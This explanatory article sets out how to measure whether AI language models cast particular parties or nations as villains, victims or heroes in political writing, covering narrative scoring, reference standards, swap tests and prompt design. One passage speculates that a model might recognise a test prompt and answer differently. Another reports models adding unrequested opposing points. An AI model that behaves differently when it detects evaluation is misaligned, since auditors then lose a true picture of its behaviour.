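# Victim and villain casting in AI-generated political narratives and how to measure it

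## Heroes, villains and victims in policy stories

In political communication, casting means presenting a person, group, party or state as the villain, victim or hero in a story about a public issue. The villain is responsible for a harm, the victim is harmed or at risk, and the hero promises to end the harm. Journalists and campaigners have long cast their stories this way. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do so too when someone asks for a news summary, opinion piece or fiction about a dispute. A model has a skew if its stories cast a particular party or nation as the villain more often than expected under a stated reference standard. Political scientists developed most of the vocabulary for describing casting by studying texts written by people, and few audits have yet applied it directly to political text generated by machines.

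### One dispute, cast twice

Take an invented rent dispute. A local paper could report it like this:

> Twelve households at Harrow Court could lose their homes after their landlord, Marsh Estates, raised rents by 18 per cent, its first increase in four years. The tenants stopped paying in March, and the company has gone to court to evict them. Help may arrive on Monday, when councillor Dana Reed brings the two sides together for talks.

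Or like this:

> Marsh Estates has received no rent since March from twelve households at Harrow Court, who stopped paying when the landlord raised the rent by 18 per cent, its first increase in four years. The company has had to go to court to evict the tenants, who could lose their homes. Help may arrive on Monday, when councillor Dana Reed brings the two sides together for talks.

Both versions contain the same facts. In the first, the tenants are the victims and Marsh Estates is the villain. The second reverses these roles, and Reed is the hero in both. The difference comes from small choices of order and wording. Each version opens with one side's loss, and in the second the words "had to" present the eviction as something the tenants forced on the company.

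A fact-checker would pass both paragraphs, so casting is a different thing from factual error. (The two can coincide, of course. Inventing a crime is a quick way to make a villain.)

It also differs from sentiment and stance, which text-analysis software most often measures in political writing. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs in text, defines sentiment as positive or negative emotional valence and stance as how an individual would answer a proposition. Its example, "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", has a positive sentiment but a negative stance towards Trump. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) likewise says that a sentiment score alone misses the political meaning of channels in which opposed camps describe the same events. The Harrow Court paragraphs are about equally gloomy, so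 a sentiment classifier would have trouble telling them apart.

Stance comes closer to casting but still doesn't capture it. Neither paragraph takes a position on the proposition "the council should cap rents". A writer who opposes rent caps can also cast tenants as victims and the council as the villain for stifling new building. An audit that scores only sentiment or stance therefore measures something related to casting, and anyone who uses its results as evidence about villains and victims has to argue for the connection.

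Otmakhova and Frermann (2025), in *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse*, argue that casting someone as a hero, villain or victim conveys a moral judgement of that character, which settles an ambivalent issue for the reader. One article they analyse, about animals and rising temperatures, casts researchers who doubt the danger as heroes and environmental activists as villains, although the topic would suggest animals as victims and humans as villains. They also annotated 100 climate articles from US outlets and found that right-leaning outlets cast scientists as heroes much more often, largely because those outlets quoted "fake experts" against climate action. Counting only how often scientists appear as heroes would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about those outlets' politics.

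Stories that cast the same characters in the same roles can also differ in emphasis. For example, two stories can both cast climate activists as the hero and the government as the villain, but one focuses on the government's failings and the other on the activists' courage. Otmakhova and Frermann call the first a "blaming" frame and the second a "heroic" one, and they record the focus separately from the roles.

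### The Narrative Policy Framework

The three roles come to political science mainly through the Narrative Policy Framework (NPF), a research approach that breaks stories about public issues into parts so that researchers can code and count them. It got its name in 2010. Its founders, Jones, McBeth and Shanahan (2022), in *A Brief Introduction to the Narrative Policy Framework*, set out five assumptions behind it:

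1. There is a reality independent of anyone's perception, but what matters for public policy is how people interpret it.
2. Those interpretations vary within limits, which people's identities, beliefs and habits of thought set. This is bounded relativity.
3. Narratives have identifiable parts that recur from one issue to the next, so it makes sense to categorise them, count them and run statistics on them.
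4. Narratives operate at three levels that affect one another: individuals, groups and coalitions, and whole cultures or institutions.
5. People process information, communicate and reason primarily through narrative.

Anyone who counts villains relies on the third assumption. The parts it refers to are four elements of narrative form. The setting is the context the narrator treats as relevant, such as geography, law or evidence. At Harrow Court it includes the four years without a rent increase, which a narrator could stress or leave out. The characters are the heroes, villains and victims, and sometimes others. The plot links the characters to each other and to the setting (first the increase, then the withheld rent, then the court). The moral is the point of the story, usually a policy solution or a call to action, and the rent paragraphs barely have one.

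By the usual minimal definition, a policy narrative needs only one character and some reference to a policy or issue. "Rising rents are driving nurses out of the city" qualifies, with nurses as victims and no villain or hero. This broad definition is useful for studying language models because it includes two-sentence summaries and answers to questions as well as full stories. Not every character needs a role, either. Gehring and Grigoletto's *Virality*, a study of 1.15 million US tweets on climate policy, treats each character as either neutral or cast as a hero, villain or victim.

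A serious objection to this counting is that a story's meaning depends on who tells it, to whom, when and where, so it might be impossible to generalise from one telling to another. Jones and colleagues call this the problem of narrative relativity and concede that scholars have argued it convincingly. Shanahan, Jones and colleagues illustrate it in *The Narrative Policy Framework* with two fights over wind turbines, one off Nantucket and one in Judith Gap, Montana. The landscapes and stakeholders differ, and "the developer" need not be the same sort of character in both.

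The reply is bounded relativity, the idea that meanings vary in patterns. Jones and colleagues suggest that if Americans had been shown an intentionally neutral story about COVID-19 vaccines in late 2020, conservatives would have taken it negatively and liberals positively. A researcher who knows a reader's ideology can therefore predict how they will read the story. On this view, researchers can generalise about content if they tie it to something systematic, either the audience's belief system or a recurring narrative strategy. In both windmill disputes, for example, supporters are likely to say that having no turbines would harm the whole nation, while opponents point to particular residents who would lose their view.

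This reply refutes the claim that meanings are random, but it doesn't show that a count of villains means the same thing in two different disputes. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that the NPF's assumptions usually go untested, and research is thinnest on the parts of the framework that the reply most depends on. In *A systematic review of the Narrative Policy Framework*, Kuenzler, Stauffer and colleagues (2025) examined 189 studies published between 2005 and 2022. They found that researchers use characters consistently, while plot and belief systems remain underused or conceptually ambiguous. They also see promise in computational methods but warn against using them at the expense of sensitivity to context. Role counts therefore rest on the best-established part of the framework, but they are most safely compared within one dispute and for one audience, since casting a landlord as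 the villain may be routine in one city's press and a pointed choice in another's.

### Devil, angel and solidarity shifts

Once researchers have counted the characters in a text, they can ask what mix of roles its narrator favours. The oldest idea is the devil shift, a term Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin introduced in 1987 for the tendency of rival political elites to see their opponents as more malicious and more powerful than they are. NPF researchers turned this misperception into a narrative strategy and put it on a single scale with the angel shift. A narrator makes a devil shift by stressing the opponents' villainy, and an angel shift by stressing the heroism of the narrator's own side.

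devil–angel score = (heroes − villains) ÷ (heroes + villains)

The score runs from −1 (all villains, a full devil shift) to +1 (all heroes, a full angel shift). Smith-Walter, Fritz and O'Doherty (2022) added a counterpart for victims in *Sanctuary Cities, Focusing Events, and the Solidarity Shift*. They named it the solidarity shift because narrators use victims to move an audience to act on someone else's behalf.

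solidarity score = (victims − heroes − villains) ÷ (victims + heroes + villains)

The solidarity score also runs from −1 to +1, and it is zero when exactly half the characters are victims. A campaign leaflet with 2 heroes, 6 villains and 4 victims has a devil–angel score of (2 − 6) ÷ 8 = −0.5 and a solidarity score of (4 − 8) ÷ 12 = −0.33.

Researchers calculate the first formula in different ways. Some divide by all the characters, including victims, which would turn the leaflet's −0.5 into −0.33. Some count only the narrator's own side as heroes and only its opponents as villains, which is closer to the definition, while others, including Smith-Walter and colleagues, count every hero and villain. Unlike an advocacy group, a language model summarising the news has no declared side, so only the version that counts every hero and villain applies unless the prompt assigns the model a narrator.

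In earlier research, the use of victims marked political side more consistently than the use of heroes and villains. Smith-Walter and colleagues review studies of American gun policy whose devil–angel results contradicted each other. In one study, the National Rifle Association made the larger devil shift, while in another, of 10,000 tweets, it and the gun-control Brady Campaign had almost the same scores, −0.04 and 0.15. But three studies found that gun-control groups used victims far more than gun-rights groups did. In research on fracking, opponents also relied more heavily on victims.

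Their own case was sanctuary cities, American jurisdictions that limit their cooperation with federal deportation efforts. They collected 559 documents from the websites of organisations that the *New York Times* and the *Boston Globe* had mentioned in coverage of the issue. They kept the 282 that were relevant policy narratives from 2010 to 2017 and coded a random 164 of them. Of these, 64 supported sanctuary policies and 66 opposed them. They left the other 34 out of the comparison because these either took no clear position or divided the coders. The study measures roles in political text directly, but all of the text was written by people.

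| Average per document | Pro-sanctuary | Anti-sanctuary |
|---|---|---|
| Heroes | 2.38 | 1.83 |
| Villains | 2.56 | 5.14 |
| Victims | 4.63 | 2.44 |
| Devil–angel score, as published | −0.08 | −0.50 |
| Devil–angel score, worked out from the average counts | −0.04 | −0.47 |
| Solidarity score, as published | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Solidarity score, worked out from the average counts | −0.03 | −0.48 |

The devil–angel result looks solid. Opponents of sanctuary policies told stories with about twice as many villains, the statistical effect was large, and the published scores sit close to what the average counts imply. (They need not match exactly, since the average of many ratios differs a little from the ratio of the averages.)

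Smith-Walter and colleagues report that the anti-sanctuary documents had the higher proportion of victims, but their solidarity scores conflict with their character counts. A score of 0.61 would mean that victims made up about 80 per cent of the characters in a typical anti-sanctuary document, whereas the average counts put them at 26 per cent, against 48 per cent on the other side. No ordinary variation in document length would explain a gap that large, because nearly every anti-sanctuary text from before 2017 had at least one villain. The formula itself is sound, so an error in the published scores seems much more likely. The counts support the opposite conclusion, that sanctuary supporters' stories relied more on victims. The comparison is also limited because all the anti-sanctuary texts came through a single organisation, the Center for Immigration Studies.

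The study also shows what these scores cannot measure. After Donald Trump's executive order against sanctuary cities in January 2017, the average number of villains in anti-sanctuary texts fell from 5.54 to 2.90, but the texts had fewer characters of every kind and the devil–angel score did not change significantly (with only ten such texts after the order, a modest change would have been hard to detect). After an undocumented immigrant killed Kathryn Steinle in San Francisco in 2015, anti-sanctuary texts cast different people as heroes. State officials had been heroes in about a quarter of the texts but almost never were afterwards, while Trump went from none to 23 per cent. The devil–angel score again showed no significant change.

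That second blind spot is the important one for studying skew. Both versions of the Harrow Court story have one hero, one villain and one victim. Both score 0 on the devil–angel scale and −0.33 on the solidarity scale, although they cast the two sides in opposite roles. The shifts describe how a narrator tells stories, but finding out which side the stories favour requires recording who is cast in each role.

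Neither formula measures strength, although the devil shift began as a claim about opponents who seem stronger than they are. Merry (2019), in *Angels versus Devils*, coded each character in e-mails and press releases from two gun-control and two gun-rights organisations as good or evil and as strong or weak. The groups glorified their own side more often than they demonised the other. Merry also found two portrayals that the single scale would misclassify, which she called the "angel in distress" and the "devil diminished".

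### What makes a character read as a villain, victim or hero

Sociologists separately arrived at the same two dimensions as Merry. In 2018, Bergstrand and Jasper's *Villains, Victims, and Heroes in Character Theory and Affect Control Theory* brought together two lines of research. The first, character theory, comes from the study of political rhetoric and images, and it sorts characters by moral quality and power. Heroes are good and strong, victims are good and weak, villains are bad and strong, and minions are bad and weak. Minions are useful targets for ridicule but don't frighten people.

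This explains much of the rent story. The tenants are easy to cast as victims because a landlord with lawyers is plainly the stronger party. To cast the landlord as the victim, the second paragraph has to make the landlord seem less powerful, so it opens with rent the landlord cannot collect and a court case the landlord "had to" bring.

In the second line of research, affect control theory, researchers ask people to rate words for identities on three scales from −4.3 to +4.3: evaluation (bad to good), potency (weak to strong) and activity (passive to active). Bergstrand and Jasper averaged ratings collected between 1977 and 2015 in North America, Europe, Asia and North Africa.

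| Word rated | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 2.61 | 2.69 | 1.39 |
| Villain | −2.66 | 0.74 | 1.09 |
| Victim | −0.57 | −2.21 | −0.84 |

Respondents across countries consistently rated heroes as character theory predicts. They rated villains as very bad but only mildly strong, and respondents in Egypt and Morocco rated them as weak. Victims were rated as weak, as expected, but contrary to the theory they were not rated as good. Their average evaluations ranged from 0.67 in one Canadian data set to −1.97 in one from Indiana. Bergstrand and Jasper suggest that pity easily turns into contempt, and that people tend to suspect victims of having deserved their suffering or failed to help themselves. They add that a villain in the same story makes this less likely, because people can blame the villain instead.

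They also used the theory's equations to calculate how far short events depart from what people expect, which the theory calls deflection. A villain harming a victim scores 1.4, which is entirely normal. A hero harming a victim scores 38.8, and anything from 23 up counts as practically impossible. These scores are predictions from a formula, based on people's ratings of single words, so they don't measure how readers take a named party in a political text. But they do suggest that filling one role narrows who can plausibly fill the others, and that "victim" without a villain is a less favourable label than it looks. An audit that counted every victim role as favourable to the group would sometimes be wrong.

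### How a language model arrives at a cast

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far. Software then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, and adds it to the text. The model learns these probabilities in training. It first learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of mostly human writing, and further rounds then push it towards the kinds of answer its developers want. Suppose someone asks a model for a paragraph on Harrow Court, and the two most likely openings are "Twelve households" and "Marsh Estates". All later probabilities depend on which one is drawn, so an early pick can tilt the whole story towards one victim or the other. The same prompt can therefore produce the first version on one run and the second on the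 next. Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, which makes the most likely wording come up more often and can hide how close the runner-up was. A single story is thus very weak evidence about a model. If the landlord is the villain in 70 stories out of 100, that proportion describes the model under that prompt and those settings, but a reader who had seen only one of the other 30 would have guessed the opposite.

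## Deciding what even casting would look like

Seventy landlord villains in 100 stories could be too many, too few or about right, depending on what an auditor compares them with. The auditor therefore needs to set a reference standard, a stated pattern of casting to compare the model's output with, before collecting any data.

The same news coverage can look biased against a group or not, depending on the comparison used. Dixon and Linz (2000), in *Overrepresentation and Underrepresentation of African Americans and Latinos as Lawbreakers*, counted the people shown committing crimes in a random sample of local television news from Los Angeles and Orange counties. People had produced all the stories, and the roles were lawbreaker and police officer, which are close to villain and hero. The sample had 55 Latino lawbreakers and 40 White ones, so Latinos played the part more often. But Latinos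 were 29 per cent of the lawbreakers on screen and 47 per cent of the people arrested in the two counties, so they were underrepresented relative to arrests. Dixon and Linz also compared roles within each group. Latino lawbreakers outnumbered Latino officers by four to one, while White officers outnumbered White lawbreakers by more than two to one.

There are five possible standards for even casting by a language model: equal treatment when the parties change places, control pairs, equal shares of each role, real-world rates, and the casting in human-written texts. Which one makes sense depends partly on how much freedom the prompt leaves the model.

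### Roles the facts fix and roles the writer chooses

If a prompt states that soldiers from Country A opened fire on a border post in Country B and killed four guards, a writer who sticks to those facts has little choice about who caused the harm and who suffered it. But a prompt that asks for a column on why a city has too few affordable homes leaves the writer free to blame landlords, the council, developers or residents who object to new building.

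In many disputes, the facts settle only part of the casting. At Harrow Court, the tenants could lose their homes and the landlord has received no rent since March, but those facts don't establish which side is the villain.

When the facts in the prompt determine a role, an auditor can check the model's casting against them, and a model that casts the guards as villains has probably got the story wrong. The auditor needs a standard from outside the prompt if the role is the writer's choice.

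### Swap tests and control pairs

A swap test compares the outputs from two prompts that are identical except that the parties have changed places. In the border example, A's soldiers fire on B's guards in half the prompts, and B's soldiers fire on A's guards in the other half. The auditor can then tell, without any outside data, whether the model treats the same act the same way regardless of who commits it.

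Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, wrote this requirement as a formula for software that scores how toxic a comment is:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

The test compares f(x), the score of a text, with f(x′), the score of the same text with one identity word exchanged for another. The two scores may differ by at most ε, a limit the auditor sets. One baseline classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98 per cent likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 per cent. In an audit of casting, f could be the share of stories in which the shooters are the villains. If that share is 0.9 when the shooters come from group A and 0.6 when they come from group B, the gap is 0.3.

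A swap test can miss a fault because it checks consistency, not accuracy. A model that always blamed the dead guards would pass. The test can also report a skew where a difference was justified. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay", a common insult, and "That's so straight", which isn't one. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and exclude them from the requirement of equal scores, which could harm the more vulnerable group. Political swaps have a similar problem when one version fits the parties' real history and the other contradicts it. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, swapped countries in invented conflicts and found that some models disputed the premise of one version but analysed the other as asked. That is unequal treatment, but it may come from a judgement about plausibility rather than a preference for one country.

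The parties also have to be interchangeable. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, compare left-wing and right-wing counterparts, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan and Planned Parenthood with the National Rifle Association. The requests match but the facts about the two subjects don't, so even a scrupulously fair writer would produce different texts. (Their list of 38 manipulation techniques includes "archetypal casting", the repeated casting of some groups as heroes or victims and of others as villains. But each pair of answers gets one overall score for rhetorical balance, so the study doesn't measure roles separately.)

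For roles the writer chooses, a swap test can only partly show whether the casting is even. An auditor can describe a city where one party runs the council and another opposes it, exchange the parties' names, and see whether blame for the housing shortage stays with the same party or moves to whichever party runs the council. The test can't show whether the governing party deserves more blame than the developers. It also doesn't work for landlords and tenants, since tenants don't set rents, or for prompts that name nobody.

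Even a well-built swap needs a baseline for its gap, because a model's outputs vary between runs and changing a name can alter the wording for no political reason. A control pair, which swaps fictional or uncontested parties, provides this baseline by showing how much the outputs differ when political associations are absent or weak. If swapping two rival states produces a gap of 0.3 and swapping two invented ones produces 0.25, most of the apparent skew is probably ordinary inconsistency.

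Control pairs require only extra prompts, but researchers need to choose the names carefully. Abboud and colleagues' uncontested pairs include France and Germany, which have a history of war. One of their fictional pairs is Lumina and Tenebris, whose names suggest light and darkness in Latin, so a model might cast Tenebris as the villain because of its name. Control pairs also can't explain a gap that remains after the comparison, which could come from a learned preference, a safety rule about certain countries, or the implausibility of one version.

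### Equal shares

The simplest standard gives every party each role equally often, and an auditor can check it from counts alone. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) defines fairness this way, as equal representation, and measures the distance between a model's actual shares and a uniform distribution. If one party is the villain in 70 per cent of stories and the other in 30 per cent, that distance is √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28. An even split would score zero. Equal shares are one version of a baseline ratio, the expected distribution of roles. *Casting criminals* (Sheikhi, 2026) compared AI-written crime stories with such a ratio.

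An audit has to check each role separately, because two groups might be cast as villains equally often while only one of them is ever cast as a victim. *Race and the misrepresentation of victimization on local television news* reports that Black and Latino people appeared on Los Angeles television more often as lawbreakers than as crime victims, while the reverse was true of White people.

A serious weakness of equal shares is that they ignore what happened. If one side started eight of ten documented border clashes, a model could meet the standard only by shifting blame onto the other side in some of its stories. Phan and colleagues list "false balance", the equal treatment of unequal arguments, as a manipulation technique alongside archetypal casting, so a model can also go wrong by overcorrecting. For example, Google suspended Gemini's image generator in February 2024 after users found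 that it produced Black Vikings and Asian Nazis without being asked to.

Equal shares also depend on which parties are compared. An even split seems reasonable for two large parties, but adding a fringe party would require a third of the villains to come from it.

### Real-world rates

An auditor can avoid false balance by using census figures, crime reports or other records to check whether the stories cast each group as villain or victim as often as its members commit or suffer such acts in real life. The records have to cover the same place, period and categories as the stories, which limits what an audit can check. For instance, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, could not benchmark non-binary people in AI-generated worker profiles because the official labour statistics had no such category.

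Official figures reflect the practices of the institutions that collect them. Dixon and Linz acknowledge that arrest rates may reflect racial discrimination, but they used them partly because they could find no other government data on perpetrators' race. If police stop one group more often, a model that matches arrest figures reproduces the effect of those stops and is still scored as even. Van der Linden and colleagues accordingly treat labour statistics as a description of the workforce, not an ideal.

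*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rested on treating groups alike, and that more than half left open whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. If a casting audit leaves the same question open, it can report a number, but nobody can tell whether a lower number would be better.

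Matching the facts can also conflict mathematically with spreading answers evenly. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, proved this for questions such as which group has the highest crime rate in the United States. If there are k groups to choose from and a model gives the correct one in a proportion a of its answers, its evenness can be no higher than:

maximum evenness = −[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a) ÷ (k − 1))] ÷ log k

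Evenness here runs from 0, when every answer names the same group, to 1, when the model names all groups equally often. With four groups, a model that is right 70 per cent of the time can reach at most 0.68, and one that is always right scores 0. The conflict between accuracy and evenness is milder for stories, because a large set of them can include every group in proportion to its real rate, but it disappears only if the real rates are equal.

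Huang and colleagues want accurate answers to factual questions, and even answers when a model has to judge particular people, as when a security guard must guess which of four customers was involved in shoplifting. A group's crime rate doesn't show which customer it was. For the same reason, an auditor can learn something about 1,000 crime stories from a rate, but very little about whether one of them has the right villain.

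The larger obstacle is that no rate exists for most political disputes. Governments count arrests and evictions, but no equivalent count shows who is to blame for inflation.

### Human-written texts

Where no official record exists, an auditor can label the roles in human-written articles on the same issue, of which there may be thousands, and check whether the model's casting is more lopsided. This works for roles the writer chooses, and the comparison is fair if the articles match the model's texts in genre, period and audience. But labelling is expensive, and the result depends heavily on whose articles the auditor includes. In the sanctuary-city documents that Smith-Walter and colleagues studied, opponents used far more villains than supporters did, so changing the mix of the two could shift the baseline.

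The baseline also varies over time and between outlets. In Dixon and Linz's sample from the mid-1990s, Black people were 37 per cent of lawbreakers on Los Angeles television but 21 per cent of those arrested. *Good Guys Are Still Always in White?* (Dixon, 2017) found that local news in Los Angeles portrayed perpetrators accurately in a later sample. The Illinois News Bureau reports that network and cable news had the opposite skew in a study by Dixon and Charlotte Williams, where Black people were 19 per cent of violent perpetrators in the news but 39 per cent of those arrested. A model trained on any of this coverage may copy its casting, so a close match with the coverage shows only that the model has added little skew of its own.

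Developers can generate the comparison texts instead. Phan and colleagues had a model write one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer on each training topic, and rewarded answers that fell midway between them. This is much cheaper than labelling newspapers. But they concede that if the two sample answers are lopsided, the trained model will learn to treat a skewed midpoint as balanced. They also point out that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily where most people agree.

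### One set of counts, three verdicts

In an invented city, Port Ansel, the Harbour Party ran the council for 13 of the past 20 years and the Hill Party for the other seven. An auditor asks a model for 200 columns on why the city has too few homes. Each column blames one party, Harbour in 130 and Hill in 70. In columns from the local newspapers, Harbour is the villain 80 per cent of the time.

| Reference standard | Expected share blaming Harbour | Model's share | Verdict |
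|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 65% | Too hard on Harbour |
| Real-world rate (years in office) | 65% | 65% | Even |
| Local newspaper columns | 80% | 65% | Too easy on Harbour |

The two gaps are too large to put down to chance with 200 columns. The pass is less certain because it depends on the auditor's decision to measure responsibility by years in office. If Harbour councils had approved most of the city's new homes, a standard based on approvals could have led to the opposite result.

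The auditor can't use these counts for a swap test, so she runs 200 more prompts that state which party governs. Harbour gets the blame in 66 of 100 columns when it is in office, and Hill in 64 of 100 when it is. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The model seems to write columns that blame whichever party runs the council, which would explain why Harbour got the blame more often in the original columns. Swapping the party names can't show whether councils deserve most of the blame for housing shortages.

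### Choosing a standard

An auditor who saw the Port Ansel table before choosing a standard could choose one that gives whatever verdict they wanted. Stating the standard, and the reason for it, before seeing any output prevents this. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) does this for image generators by declaring a target distribution at the start, without claiming that the target is universal. A universal target is unlikely to be found because, as *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues, different populations and uses impose different requirements on the same model.

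The best guide to the choice is whether the stated facts fix who is the victim and who is the villain. If they do, a swap test with control pairs should come first. If the writer chooses the roles, human-written texts from named outlets on each side are usually more informative, provided the auditor has the resources to label them.

The auditor should also name a second standard in advance and report its result beside the main one, whatever it is. bidt's *Does AI appear fairer than it actually is?* notes that researchers disagree about when to speak of bias, though cases that greatly exaggerate differences between groups are generally uncontroversial. A model that blamed Harbour in 95 per cent of columns would exceed every figure in the table, so the choice of standard would hardly matter. At 65 per cent the result would depend on the standard, and an auditor who had committed to both equal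 shares and newspaper columns would have to report that the model blamed Harbour more often than an even split would, but less often than the local press did.

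## Writing the prompts and collecting the texts

The Port Ansel auditor asked for columns about housing. If she had asked about crime, or for short stories, she might have counted a different share of Harbour villains from the same model. An auditor therefore has to choose the issues, genres and wording of the prompts as carefully as the reference standard.

### Issues and genres

Every party has grievances it prefers to talk about. In the United States, Democrats tend to raise gun violence and the cost of health care, and Republicans tend to raise illegal immigration and urban crime. Prompts about guns and health care will produce many narratives with gun lobbyists and insurers as villains, even if the model is even-handed. The simplest remedy is to take the same number of issues from each party's platform, add some that both parties complain about, such as inflation, and report the results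 for each issue separately.

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) took its issues from real users instead. The researchers started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of chatbot conversations, and used filters and GPT-4 to find about 32,000 that concerned politics. They used software to group similar messages into clusters, then discarded spam and other unsuitable clusters, which left 212 issues. They gave each issue a neutral wording ("capitalism"), a favourable one ("capitalism being good") and an unfavourable one ("capitalism being bad").

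The requests came from the same conversations. Four annotators went through 8,700 messages that asked for help with writing, replaced the issue with a blank and cut any slanted words. They kept everything else, including misspellings, so one template reads "write me a poeem about" followed by the blank. This produced 3,916 templates. Filling each one with 212 issues, each worded three ways, gives 2,490,576 prompts.

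Röttger and colleagues ran a quarter of these on ten models in November 2024 and July 2025. They labelled each reply by how far it favoured or opposed the issue, but did not label roles. With neutral wording, every model took the same stance in at least half of its replies on more than 70 per cent of issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those its usual stance was for or against rather than neutral. For 20 issues, the researchers also compared the replies with the views of American voters on the website iSideWith. On a scale from −1 (all against) to +1 (all in favour), GPT-4o-mini differed by an average of 0.27 from Democratic voters and 0.81 from Republican voters, and the other models were similar. The voters were volunteers, and the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole.

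These results are good evidence that models have default positions, but a list of issues from real conversations is realistic, not balanced. "Helping the homeless" was among the issues GPT-4o-mini wrote about most favourably, and few people would argue against it. Users' messages can also lean heavily one way. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, sorted the political messages released with IssueBench and found 54 one-sided opinion messages about immigration, of which 44 favoured restricting it. Researchers auditing casting can borrow phrasing from real users, but they should choose the issues themselves.

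Some genres need a villain more than others. A short story about a political dispute will usually have an antagonist, but a news summary doesn't need one. A model could look balanced in summaries and badly skewed in fiction, so an audit should use several genres and include all of them for every issue and both parties.

Small additions to the prompt can also matter. In *Style over Story* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2025), six models chose from a list of 200 story features, and they chose features to do with character 29 per cent less often when the instructions stressed creativity than under plain ones. The models were choosing features rather than writing about politics, but the result is a reason not to ask for a "creative" story about one party and just a "story" about the other.

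### Naming the parties and asking for a side

A prompt can leave the model to choose the parties, name them, or ask for a piece that takes one side.

| Prompt type | Example | What the casting shows |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Write a column on why Port Ansel has too few homes. | Whom the model picks as the villain |
| Fixed-party | The Harbour Party runs Port Ansel's council and the Hill Party opposes it. Write a column on why the city has too few homes. | How the model treats a given party in a given position |
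| Partisan | Write a column for Hill Party members that blames Harbour for the housing shortage. | Mostly whether the model follows instructions |

Open prompts can turn up villains the auditor never thought of, such as foreign investors or planning officials. But many of the texts may not mention the parties, which leaves little to count. Fixed-party prompts avoid this and make a swap test possible, but they can't show whether the model would have brought up either party without being asked.

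Any of these prompts can assign roles by accident. Chalkidis compared two ways of writing prompts about six political topics. One used templates like those in IssueBench. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote whole prompts after seeing examples from real users. Three other models judged the replies on a scale from −2 to +2, where 0 is neutral. For supposedly neutral requests for information about climate change, GPT 5.4 mini's replies leaned towards treating it as urgent by 1.63 points with templates and 0.39 with AI-written prompts. Across all the neutral prompts, the average distance from zero was 0.48 for templates and 0.07 for AI-written prompts.

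Chalkidis traces most of the difference to the phrases that filled the blanks. One supposedly neutral phrase was "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", which already has an aggressor and a target, so a model that goes on to cast Russia as the villain may only be following the prompt. (The phrase is accurate, of course. The trouble comes when an auditor counts the resulting villain as the model's own choice.)

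A swap test removes some of this slant. If the prompt's wording disfavors whichever party runs the council, swapping the parties puts each in that position once, and the effect cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the slanted wording stays with one party, as when a prompt always says "regime" for one government and "administration" for the other. The safest method is to write one prompt and exchange only the names.

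Human raters found prompts written by a model about as believable as real ones, and more believable than templates. Other models could pick out the templates more easily than people could, so a model might recognise a test and answer differently, though Chalkidis didn't check whether this happens. But the model that writes the prompts may favour one side's account of who is to blame, so a person from each side should read the prompts before the audit starts.

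Results from partisan prompts are the easiest to misread. When asked to, GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote favourable texts on 167 of the 212 IssueBench issues and unfavourable texts on 197. Chalkidis therefore argues that writing requests mostly measure compliance with an instruction. If a user asks for an attack on Harbour and gets one, the text is almost no evidence of how the model would cast Harbour without that instruction.

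Unequal obedience to partisan prompts is more informative. Röttger and colleagues found that the more often models wrote purely favourable texts about an issue by default, the less often they wrote purely unfavourable ones on request (correlation −0.58). They also found that models often added an unrequested opposing point. In a casting audit, the equivalent would be a model that writes a pure attack on Harbour but includes a sympathetic paragraph about Hill in the matching attack on Hill. Partisan prompts are therefore worth including in mirrored pairs, as long as their results stay out of the main count.

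A prompt can also suggest a side without telling the model to take it. GPT 5.4 mini's answers leaned further towards Ukraine when the question presupposed a pro-Ukrainian view, but they didn't lean towards Russia when the question presupposed a pro-Russian one.

An audit in a second language is almost a separate audit, because a literal translation can turn a neutral term for a party into a hostile one, and the model's training texts differ between languages and may cast the same dispute differently. Native speakers should check the translated prompts, and the auditor should report each language separately. Models from different countries can also differ within one language. In IssueBench, which is entirely in English, the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek often wrote neutrally about internet restrictions in China, while the other models were clearly critical.

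### How many texts to collect

An auditor who wants 20 texts can run one prompt 20 times or run 20 differently worded prompts once each. The second option is usually better, because an accidental slant in a single prompt would affect all 20 texts. IssueBench supports this approach. Röttger and colleagues collected five replies to every prompt but found that one would have given almost the same results. Using 250 of their 1,000 templates would also have made hardly any difference, and they recommend about 250 templates with one reply each for future work.

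Few auditors can label that many texts for every issue, so the grid below is a smaller design for fixed-party prompts about the two main American parties.

| Choice | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | 6 | Gun violence, health costs, illegal immigration, urban crime, inflation, national debt |
| Party orders | 2 | Democrats govern and Republicans oppose, then the reverse |
| Genres | 5 | News summary, opinion column, short story, speech by a local resident, answer to a question |
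| Samples | 20 | Twenty wordings, each used once with each party order |

This gives 6 × 2 × 5 × 20 = 1,200 texts per model, or 600 for each party order. Suppose the governing party is the villain in about half of them. The margin of error on the gap between the two party orders would then be about 6 percentage points, so the grid could reliably pick up an overall gap of 10 points. (The true margin is somewhat wider if texts from similar prompts resemble each other.)

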